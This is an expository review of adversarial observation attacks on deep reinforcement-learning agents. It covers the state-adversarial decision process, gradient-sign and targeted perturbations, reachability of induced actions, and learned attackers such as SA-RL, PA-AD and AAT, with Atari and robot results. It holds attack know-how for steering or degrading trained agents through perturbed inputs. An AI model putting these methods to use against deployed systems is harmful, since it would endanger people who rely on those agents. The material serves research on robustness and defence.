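# Targeted and untargeted observation attacks on deep reinforcement-learning agents

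## The victim agent, the altered observation and the attacker's goal

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions. The network takes in an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network's weights until its actions earn a lot of reward. In an observation attack, the attacker alters the picture that a trained agent (the victim) receives, often too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves the weights and the game itself unchanged. The victim then takes an action that it would not have taken on the true picture.

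Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that such alterations sharply lower the scores of agents that play Atari games. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) also tried to bring the agent to a game state that the attacker had picked. An attack is untargeted if it aims only to lower the score, and targeted if it aims at a particular outcome, which can mean several different things.

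### Pong as a Markov decision process

Pong is enough to introduce the machinery. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and whoever misses it loses the point.

The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$ in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*. $S$ is the set of states; in Pong, a state specifies the positions and motion of the ball and paddles. $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. $R$ gives the reward for each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*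 (2017) uses a version of Pong in which the actions are up, down and stand, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continues.

A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. What training tries to make large is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the game at step $T$:

$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

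A bad paddle move usually brings no immediate penalty, because the −1 reward arrives only when the ball goes past. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, losing a point twenty steps from now lowers the present return by about 0.82, so a well-trained agent has reason to move early.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the first of the two agents that the early attack papers lean on, the deep Q-network or DQN. It is a value-based agent: the network estimates how good each action is, and the policy follows from the estimates. The quantity it estimates, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

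$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

which puts the value of an action equal to the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Training shrinks the gap between the two sides. The finished network has one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the other agent, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which clearly outperformed three value-based methods on Atari games. A3C is a policy-gradient agent: training adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. The actor outputs a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the expected return from the current state. Training uses that estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. A3C gives an attacker action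 probabilities directly, whereas DQN gives scores, of which only the largest matters.

Neither agent receives the state itself. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues receives the last four frames of the screen in greyscale, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the frames are stacked because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

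### Where the attacker sits

The attacker stands between the environment and the victim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this arrangement a formal model, which they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with another from a set $B(s)$ of permitted replacements, typically close neighbours of $s$. With the replacement written as $s_t+\delta_t$, one step of an attacked game goes like this:

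$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The perturbation $\delta_t$ appears only in the first expression. An attacker can draw a false ball on the victim's screen, but the real ball stays on its course, and the victim loses the point only if the false image makes it move its paddle to the wrong place. An observation attacker therefore differs from an opponent in a two-player game, whose own moves change the true state.

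A toy example by Zhang and colleagues shows that the attack depends entirely on how the victim responds to what it observes. In an environment with three states, an attacker who misreports every state can reduce the reward of the policy that is optimal without an attacker to zero. A policy that acts at random in all three states keeps its mediocre reward because it doesn't use the observation.

In Atari agents, the $s$ in $s+\delta$ is a stack of four frames, three of which the victim has already received. Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations for the whole stack. Hussenot and colleagues object that this amounts to editing the agent's memory and that, depending on the implementation, a frame may be perturbed several times as it passes through the stack, so that its total change exceeds the stated limit. Their own attacks alter only the newest frame. This attacker is more believable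 but also more constrained, because its changes to earlier frames stay in the stack and it has to work around them.

### Perturbing one observation

The attacker's budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change to an observation that the rules allow, measured in a stated norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms commonly used for images. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. $L_0$ is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed.

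Huang and colleagues also used the $L_1$ norm, the sum of all the changes, which lets the attacker spend the whole budget on a few pixels, and their pictures of Pong show how much the choice matters. Under $L_1$ the best perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. Under $L_\infty$ it changed the picture so slightly that conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image wiped the change out altogether. The DQN agent missed the ball both times. (The second result presumably needs an attacker who can write to the network's input after any such conversion; someone who controlled only an 8-bit screen could not deliver it.)

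Budgets in different papers can be in different units and must be converted before they are compared. Lin and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and allow a change of 0.007, which is a little under two of the 255 steps between black and white. Hussenot and colleagues count in those steps, so an $\epsilon$ of 1 in their experiments is about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale.

A change of two grey levels per pixel can matter to a network that plays Pong well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear function $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs to explain how such small changes add up. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A DQN input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Under a budget of 0.007, the output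 of a linear unit that read all of them would move by about $198m$, while a change to one pixel would move it by about $0.007m$. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the reasoning to apply, and the success of the attack based on it is decent evidence for their argument.

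That attack is the fast gradient sign method. Let $J(s,a)=-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ be the loss for action $a$, which is small when the victim gives $a$ a high probability. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the observation tells the attacker, pixel by pixel, whether brightening would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget:

$$s_{\text{untargeted}}=s+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s J(s,a^{*})\big)$$

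In image classification, the loss is computed against the true label. An agent's observation has no true label, so Huang and colleagues use the action $a^{*}$ that the victim ranks highest, assuming that a trained agent usually chooses well. The formula pushes the victim away from $a^{*}$ but does not control which action replaces it.

To choose the replacement, the attacker makes two changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the resulting formula for image classes, and it carries over to actions directly:

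$$s_{\text{action-targeted}}=s-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s J(s,a^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $a^{\text{adv}}$ is the action that the attacker wants, and the minus sign makes the perturbation lower the loss for that action instead of raising it. Both changes are necessary, because reversing the sign while keeping $a^{*}$ would only make the victim favor the action it was already going to take more strongly.

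Suppose the victim assigns probabilities of 0.90 to up, 0.07 to stand and 0.03 to down. An attack using the untargeted formula succeeds once up is no longer the most likely action, whether stand or down replaces it. An attack using the action-targeted formula with down as its target must make the least likely action more likely than both of the others. If the game had only two actions, the two formulas would give the same perturbation, because lowering the probability of one action raises that of the other.

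Attacking DQN takes one extra step because its policy picks the action with the largest score. Most tiny changes to the input leave that choice unchanged, so the policy's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no information. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax when they compute the perturbation. The victim still takes the action with the largest score.

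Hussenot and colleagues found that a single gradient step is enough to stop a policy from taking its preferred action but not accurate enough to make it take a particular one. An attacker can try to fix this by taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient and clipping the total change to the budget after each one. In Kurakin and colleagues' image experiments, the one-step untargeted method caused errors on roughly 63 to 69 per cent of pictures, and an iterated version aimed at the least likely class caused errors on more than 99 per cent. Those figures count any error, so they overstate how often an attacker gets the model to output a chosen class.

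Carlini and Wagner minimise $\lVert\delta\rVert_p+c\cdot f(s+\delta)$, the size of the change plus a weighted penalty $f$ that is zero or negative only when the target class has the highest score. They search for the smallest weight $c$ at which the target class scores highest, which keeps the change close to the smallest that achieves this. Lin and colleagues use this method for both of their attacks, with the victim's actions in place of image classes.

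All of these methods need a network's gradient. An attacker with white-box access takes it from the victim, while one with black-box access has to find a substitute.

### What an attack can aim at

An attack on an image classifier is judged on a single input. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as strictly less powerful in this setting, since an untargeted attack is roughly a more efficient way of trying every target and keeping the nearest. That ranking does not hold for agents. Lin and colleagues point out that any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, whereas success against an agent is measured by how much reward the attacker takes away. In a video game, a wrong move while the ball is at the far end of the screen may take away none. An attacker who wants only a low return therefore still has good reason to choose the victim's action with care.

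An attack can target the action the victim takes at one step, the state it reaches some steps later, or the policy it follows (or the reward it collects) throughout. Huang and colleagues' attack has none of these targets; Lin and colleagues named it the uniform attack because it perturbs the observation at every time step. Their own strategically timed attack perturbs observations only at steps where the victim strongly prefers one action. Their enchanting attack plans a route to a chosen state $H$ steps ahead, where $H$ is the horizon, and perturbs the observations to make the victim follow it. Behaviour-targeted attacks, such as Hussenot and colleagues', impose a different policy.

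| Attack | Action at one step | State reached later | Policy or reward throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No choice, only away from the victim's preferred action | No choice | No choice; the goal is a lower return |
| Strategically timed | The victim's least-preferred action | No choice | No choice; the goal is a lower return |
| Enchanting | The next action in the attacker's plan | One chosen state, $H$ steps ahead | No choice |
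| Behaviour-targeted | Usually the action that the other policy would take | Whatever states that policy visits | Another policy or another reward |

"Uniform" and "strategically timed" describe an attack's schedule, while "enchanting" and "behaviour-targeted" describe its goal, which may be why people mix them up. The strategically timed attack aims only to lower the victim's return, and the attacker doesn't choose the state where the victim ends up. It is often presented beside the enchanting attack as if both steered the agent to a chosen state. The two attacks do come from the same paper and use the same perturbation method, and in both the attacker chooses a particular action for the victim at every perturbed step. Lin and colleagues distinguish their goals clearly, but later summaries can be less clear. In a single sentence on related work, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker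 who may strike at only some time steps and who plans to lure the victim to a target state, which reads as though one attack did both.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues, reports a better classification by You and colleagues, which divides attacks into untargeted attacks at every step, strategically timed untargeted attacks, and targeted attacks. The term "targeted" still needs care, because the method that You and colleagues propose, as Wu and colleagues describe it, pulls the victim towards an intermediate "deceptive" policy in order to maximise the loss of reward. Judged by that goal, the attack is untargeted, even though it uses a specific policy to achieve it.

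Formally, every goal in the table could be treated as a case of the last column. Lowering the return is the same as pursuing the victim's reward with its sign reversed, and reaching a state is the same as collecting a reward given only in that state. The levels are still worth separating because each defines success differently. An untargeted attack is measured by the lost return, and a state-targeted one by how close the victim came to the chosen state. For an attack that imposes a policy, a natural measure is the action match rate, the share of steps at which the victim took the attacker's desired action. An attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. When Hussenot and colleagues used perturbations to push a DQN agent towards the choices of Rainbow, a generally stronger agent, the victim's score went up.

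## How altered observations become control over actions and states

An observation attacker can affect the game only through the victim's actions, so its control depends on which actions it can cause in each state and which states those actions lead to.

### Inducible actions

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give a definition of the actions that an attacker can induce. For a victim with policy $\pi$ in state $s$, they are

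$$A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a\in A:\ \pi(\tilde s)=a\ \text{ for some }\ \tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)\},$$

where $B_\epsilon(s)$ contains every observation within the budget $\epsilon$ of the true one. The true observation is itself in $B_\epsilon(s)$, so the victim's normal action always belongs to the set. If it is the only member, the attacker has no influence in that state. A larger budget can add actions but never removes any.

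The definition assumes a deterministic victim, such as a DQN. If the victim samples its actions, as A3C can, the attacker instead chooses among probability distributions over actions. One altered observation might raise the probability of "down" to 0.6 and another to 0.9.

There are far too many permitted pictures to find the inducible actions by trying each one. A successful attack proves that an action is inducible, but a failed attack does not rule the action out, since a better search might have succeeded. Liang and colleagues instead compute upper and lower bounds on the output of each layer of the network over all of $B_\epsilon(s)$, and keep every action that the bounds cannot rule out. The resulting set contains all the inducible actions and possibly some that no perturbation can produce.

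Attack tests and certification can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues report an "action certification rate", the share of steps at which they can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the victim's action. One of the DQN agents that they trained for robustness kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under a ten-step gradient attack, yet its certification rate was zero. These results don't show whether a stronger attack would have lowered the score, whether the bounds were too loose, or whether the attack changed some actions without costing the agent points.

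### The attacker's own decision process

Because the victim's weights stay fixed, it always chooses its action from the same distribution, $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$, when it receives a given false observation $\hat s$. The attacker can therefore treat the victim's policy as part of the environment's dynamics, like the way a ball bounces in a game.

The state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues is a tuple $(S,A,B,R,P,\gamma)$, an ordinary decision process with the permitted replacements $B$ added. They prove that, once $\pi$ is fixed, finding the best attack amounts to finding the best policy in another, ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the true states and its moves are the false observations. Its transition probabilities are

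$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_{a\in A}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

For each action, the formula multiplies the probability that the agent takes the action when shown the false observation by the probability that the action leads from the true state to $s'$, then adds the products. To keep the attacker within its budget, Zhang and colleagues assign any false observation outside $B(s)$ a reward so low that the best attacker never uses one.

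*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) had derived the same transition formula a year earlier, and *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the fixed victim as part of the attacker's environment. This allows the attacker to use standard methods. An attacker that knows both the environment and the victim can compute the best attack by planning, and one that knows neither can learn an attack by trial and error, as some of the strongest untargeted attackers do. Zhang and colleagues also show that the attacker gains nothing by randomising, because at least one best attack always shows the same false observation in the same true state.

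This last result requires a victim that responds only to its current observation. If altered frames remain in the victim's four-frame stack, the true state of the game no longer determines how the victim will respond to the next frame, so the attacker has to include the altered frames in the state. Likewise, if the victim has a memory, the attacker has to include its contents. The formula still holds in both cases, but for a decision process with a larger state space.

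Nothing in the formula depends on what the attacker wants. Its goal enters through a separate reward, which McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, write as a function $g$ of the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. The attacker looks for the attack policy $\nu$ that achieves

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, g(s_t,a_t,r_t)\right].$$

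The attack is untargeted if the attacker's reward is $g=-r$ and targeted if $g$ is anything other than $-r$ or a rescaling of it, such as a reward of 1 for reaching a chosen state. To impose a policy $\pi^\dagger$, McMahan and colleagues set $g=1$ when the victim's action equals $\pi^\dagger(s)$ and $g=0$ otherwise. Russo and Proutiere mention an attack on a control system in which the attacker's reward is proportional to the energy the victim uses. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns the attacker's reward from human preferences.

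McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment's description. This result is less alarming when observations are images, because the description then has to cover every possible screen. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the state and action spaces of the attacker's decision process are both as large as the victim's state space, which makes learning the attack directly intractable for video games.

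They suggest looking at the policy that results from the attack. If the attacker shows $h(s)$ in place of $s$, the victim behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy

$$\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid h(s)).$$

An observation attack therefore in effect replaces the victim's policy with another from a limited set, whose size depends on the victim and the budget. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the attacker can work with at most 18 action probabilities per state instead of tens of thousands of pixel values. A targeted attacker can impose $\pi^\dagger$ perfectly on a deterministic victim only if $\pi^\dagger(s)$ is inducible in every state the victim visits while following $\pi^\dagger$.

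### What the attacker cannot reach

The attacker can bring the victim only to states that lie at the end of a chain of inducible actions. Let $\mathcal{R}_0$ contain just the starting state. The states that the attacker can reach in $k+1$ steps are then

$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1}=\{s':\ P(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \text{ for some }\ s\in\mathcal{R}_k,\ a\in A_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)\}.$$

A target that is easy to reach under the game's rules may still lie outside every one of these sets. This happens when every route to it passes through a state where the attacker can't make the victim take the needed action, even if the attacker has near-total control everywhere else. A state on the victim's normal route is a trivial target because the victim reaches it without any attack.

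If a victim acts the same way on all nearby inputs, an attacker can't change its actions by altering its observations, whatever reward the attacker pursues. A policy that ignores its observations is therefore completely protected, but it usually performs badly. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, with $\gamma=0.99$, the random policy has a value of 50 from every state, half of what the best policy achieves when nobody attacks. A policy that always takes the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. The attacker can't change the value of either policy.

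Victims that respond only a little to nearby inputs are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues bound the most that an untargeted attacker can take away:

$$\max_s\left[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi}(s)\right]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the victim's expected return without an attack and $\tilde V_\pi$ its return under the best attack. $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The constant is

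$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802 and no policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if no perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. For a DQN the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees no loss if no perturbation changes the chosen action, and is uninformative otherwise. Russo and Proutiere's version has a different constant but is about equally loose at these values. Both bounds support the qualitative claim that smoother policies are safer, but neither can be used to estimate how much control an attacker has over a typical Atari agent.

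The bounds are loose partly because they have to allow for the worst-case environment. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two routes home that earn the same reward when nobody interferes. One passes close to a bomb, where a very small change of action is enough to cause disaster. A small inducible set near the attacker's target can be more useful to the attacker than a large set somewhere harmless.

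### Leaving one action and landing on another

An untargeted attack on a deterministic agent needs only an allowed perturbation that makes the agent choose any action other than its preferred one, while a targeted attack needs one that produces a specific replacement. Every perturbation that produces the specific replacement therefore also succeeds as an untargeted attack. When the agent has many actions, far more perturbations may succeed only as untargeted attacks.

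An untargeted attacker normally has the advantage of not needing to cause a particular wrong action. It loses this advantage in states where only one mistake is harmful, because it must then cause that specific mistake, as a targeted attacker would.

### A corridor of five cells

Over several steps, the goals also differ in how many successful perturbations they need. A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, isolates this difference. The victim starts in cell 2 and walks right, earning a reward of 1 if it reaches cell 4. The episode ends in cell 0 or cell 4. In cells 1 and 2, a perturbation turns "right" into "left" with probability 0.9. In cell 3, no perturbation within the budget does so. Because there are only two actions, preventing "right" is as hard as forcing "left".

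Suppose the attacker perturbs every observation in cells 1 and 2. From cell 2, the transition formula then gives the victim a 0.9 chance of moving to cell 1 and a 0.1 chance of moving to cell 3, from which it heads to cell 4.

| Steps taken | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 |
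| 3 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8829 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.109 |

Suppose the episode stops after three steps. The attacker then keeps the victim from cell 4 with probability 0.90 but brings it to cell 0 with probability only 0.81. Keeping it from cell 4 takes one success, at the first step, because the victim is then in cell 1, three steps from cell 4, with only two steps left. The attacker could stop there without lowering the 0.90 probability. Bringing the victim to cell 0 takes two successes in a row, which has probability $0.9^2=0.81$. In the 0.09 of cases that make up the difference, the victim is still somewhere in the corridor, which satisfies only the untargeted attacker.

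Without the time limit this difference disappears. Let $x$ be the probability that the victim, now in cell 2, eventually reaches cell 0. It gets there by two successes, or by one success and one failure that put it back in cell 2 for another attempt:

$$x=0.9\,(0.9+0.1x),\qquad x=\frac{0.81}{0.91}\approx 0.89$$

Without the deadline, the victim eventually reaches one of the two end cells with probability 1, so keeping it from one means bringing it to the other. Both attackers therefore succeed with a probability of about 0.89. The untargeted attacker's probability falls slightly, because some victims that the deadline would have stopped now reach cell 4. The state-targeted attacker's probability rises by more, because it can now succeed even after a failure in cell 1.

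Even when each perturbation succeeds with probability 0.9, an attack's chance of reaching its goal depends on how many successes the goal needs and whether the attacker can try again after a failure. Without retries, an attack that needs $k$ independent successes, each with probability $p$, succeeds with probability $p^k$, so distant targets are much harder to reach.

Adding a third action again makes it difficult for the attacker to induce the specific action it wants. Suppose a perturbation in cell 1 or 2 still moves the victim off "right" with probability 0.9, but the victim now steps left with probability 0.6 and stands still with probability 0.3. Within three steps, the attacker keeps the victim from cell 4 with probability 0.87, nearly as before, but its chance of getting the victim to cell 0 drops from 0.81 to about 0.58. Standing still is almost as good as stepping left for keeping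 the victim from cell 4, but it delays the victim's arrival at cell 0.

Suppose instead that the victim in the original two-action corridor resists every perturbation in cell 1 as well as in cell 3. The victim can no longer reach cell 0, so the state-targeted attacker's chance of success is zero. The untargeted attacker still has a 0.90 chance over three steps, because it never needed to succeed in cell 1. With no time limit, however, it can only delay the victim's arrival at cell 4.

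The corridor also shows why an untargeted attacker has to plan. In the version where cell 1 is vulnerable and there is no time limit, with $\gamma=0.99$, going right from cell 2 is worth 0.99 to an unattacked victim and going left about 0.97, since a left step only delays the reward by two steps. An attacker using these values would conclude that a left step does almost no harm. If the attack continues, however, a victim that has just stepped left has only about a 0.01 chance of ever reaching cell 4, so the attacker needs the values that hold while it keeps attacking. Russo and Proutiere make this criticism of earlier gradient attacks, which relied on the victim's unperturbed policy or action values to rate actions.

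Sun and colleagues call an attacker myopic if it chooses each perturbation without planning ahead, and contrast it with one that leads the victim into a trap. Cell 0 is such a trap, and an untargeted attacker that plans well steers the victim there with the same perturbations as an attacker that targeted cell 0 from the start.

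## Untargeted attacks: at every step and at chosen moments

### Perturbing every observation

In the earliest untargeted attacks, Huang and colleagues computed a new one-step gradient perturbation for every observation, regardless of how much the agent's next action mattered. They tested the attack in four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) against agents trained with DQN, A3C and TRPO, which, like A3C, trains the policy directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten runs.

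In many of these combinations, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, cut the return by half or more. To compare norms, Huang and colleagues took a perturbation that changes every input number by $\epsilon$ and set each norm's budget to the size of that perturbation in that norm. For an input of 28,224 numbers, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 becomes an $L_1$ budget of about 28, enough to switch 28 of them from black to white. At equal $\epsilon$, the $L_1$ attack did the most damage. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to $L_\infty$ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

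The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but it still matters whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Kos and Song (2017) tested this in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* with an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered its score. Gradient perturbations of only 0.001 and 0.005 defeated it.

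Hussenot and colleagues found the same contrast in Space Invaders with Rainbow, a stronger variant of DQN. Changing each pixel by at most 0.1 grey levels cut Rainbow's return by more than half, and at 0.2 the agent did no better than one acting at random. Gaussian noise under the same $L_\infty$ limit did much less damage. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.1 grey levels is about 0.0004, less than half of Huang and colleagues' 0.001. The one-step gradient method worked well, but a version that takes several steps with momentum worked better.

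An attacker can reuse a perturbation across several frames. When Kos and Song perturbed only every tenth frame, the attack did little harm. When they computed a perturbation every tenth frame and also added it to the frames in between, the attack was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. Both attacks compute perturbations equally often, so the difference comes from how many frames they alter. Neighbouring frames of Pong look much alike, which is probably why an old perturbation still works on them.

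Hussenot and colleagues reused a single mask for the whole game. They recorded an unattacked game, summed the gradients over all its frames, and built the mask from that sum. With an $L_2$ budget of 1, the mask reduced Rainbow to random play. The $L_\infty$ version was ineffective, plausibly because it changes every pixel by the full amount, including pixels whose gradients change direction from frame to frame, whereas the $L_2$ version concentrates the change on pixels that matter consistently.

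### Pushing toward the worst action

An untargeted attack pushes the victim off its preferred action without controlling which action replaces it. Kos and Song mapped the actions that their Pong agent chose across a two-dimensional slice of the images around one frame. Pong's six actions have only three effects (up, down and nothing), but the map was fragmented even with duplicate actions merged, so a small change in the perturbation's direction can make the victim choose a different move.

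Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore defined an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more likely. The worst action is the one with the lowest action value in the true state, and the attacker looks for a nearby observation $\tilde s$ that solves

$$\min_{\tilde s}\ -\ln\pi(a_w\mid\tilde s),\qquad a_w=\arg\min_a Q(s,a).$$

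Suppose the values of up, stand and down are 0.80, 0.78 and −0.60. Replacing up with stand lowers the value of the victim's action by 0.02, while replacing up with down lowers it by 1.40.

Pattanaik and colleagues also had the attacker test perturbations before applying one. Their simplest attack draws many random perturbations, finds the action the victim would take under each, looks up that action's value in the true state, and applies the perturbation that leads to the lowest value. A stronger version follows the gradient of the loss above and samples only the step size.

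They tested both on cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and mountain car (driving an underpowered car out of a valley). The gradient version lowered the return most, followed by random sampling with the check, then Huang and colleagues' method, which applies its perturbation without checking. That ranking probably depends on the tasks. A cart-pole observation has four numbers and a mountain-car observation two, so a few hundred random draws cover the possibilities fairly well. Random draws would probably do much worse on images, as the noise experiments in Pong and Space Invaders suggest.

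Pushing the victim toward $a_w$ can be the wrong choice over a whole episode, even when the push works perfectly, because $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return if the victim plays normally after one bad move.

### Attackers that learn to look ahead

An attacker can learn the long-term effects of its perturbations by trial and error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a second neural network to attack a fixed victim, a method that later papers call SA-RL. The attacking network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is trimmed to fit the budget. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The method needs no gradients from the victim, but it requires running the victim many times.

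They compared SA-RL with their own earlier attack, Robust Sarsa, on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, which earn reward for moving forward. Robust Sarsa made the robots fail and cut their return to a small positive value, less than a tenth of normal. SA-RL drove the return far below zero by making the robots move backward, which an attacker that only stopped them at each step would never have found.

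Zhang and colleagues' gridworld example shows that an agent can be vulnerable even without a neural network. The victim follows an exact optimal policy stored as a table, and collects +1 for reaching the goal when it isn't attacked. An attacker that can misreport the victim's position by one cell makes it walk repeatedly into a trap worth −1. They give the resulting return as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 the discounted return can't fall below −10.

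Because SA-RL is impractical with image observations, Sun and colleagues split the attacker's job between two components in PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director). The "director" is a learned network that outputs the direction in which the victim's action probabilities should shift, for example from "up" toward "down". The "actor" uses the victim's gradients, with no learning of its own, to find the permitted perturbation that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. The director learns from the reward the victim loses over time.

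The same paper proves that at least one best attack always pushes the victim's policy as far as the budget allows, so the director only needs to choose a direction. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD requires white-box access.

Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD outperformed earlier attacks in every environment they tried. A later comparison, in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to PA-AD. It tested several attacks on agents playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The table gives the victims' average return over ten runs. In the black-box columns, the attacker computed its perturbations on a substitute agent.

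| Attack | DQN, white-box | A3C, white-box | DQN, black-box | A3C, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 385 | 356 | 385 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 34 | 35 | 118 | 120 |
| Strategically timed | 58 | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 54 | 98 | 124 |
| He and colleagues' AAT | 7 | 8 | 28 | 20 |

With white-box access, PA-AD left both victims with more points than the one-step gradient method did. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the set the director searches contains a best attack, because training can still fail to find it. PA-AD was also run as a baseline in someone else's paper, so it may not have been tuned as well as it was by its inventors. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about calling any learned attack "optimal".

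AAT, the advantage-based adversarial transformer, is He and colleagues' own method. Despite the word "temporal" in the paper's title, it perturbs every step and doesn't choose moments. Its novelty is that each perturbation depends on a record of earlier states, actions and perturbations, which the network reads through several windows of different lengths. It learns from recorded attacks, and for each perturbation it estimates an advantage $A$, meaning how much better than expected that perturbation was for the attacker. Overestimated advantages could mislead the training, so the method compresses them:

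$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}$$

With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 9 becomes 0.9. During an attack, one network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and another generates a perturbation to match it.

He and colleagues suggest that PA-AD does worse because it ignores earlier perturbations. In theory, a record of past perturbations helps only if altered frames remain in the victim's stack or memory, though in practice it might also make a good attack easier to learn. The Breakout table compares whole methods, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the history and how much from the advantage estimates.

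### Attacking only when the victim has a strong preference

The main argument for attacking at fewer steps is that altering every frame gives a defender many chances to notice. Kos and Song tried a simple way to choose the steps. Their attacker perturbs a frame only when the A3C critic's estimate of future return exceeds 1.4, on the theory that the agent is then close to scoring. This altered about 120 frames per episode and worked much better than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

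But a high expected return doesn't mean the next action matters. Once the ball in Pong has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will win the point whatever it does. The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues uses the agent's preference between actions instead.

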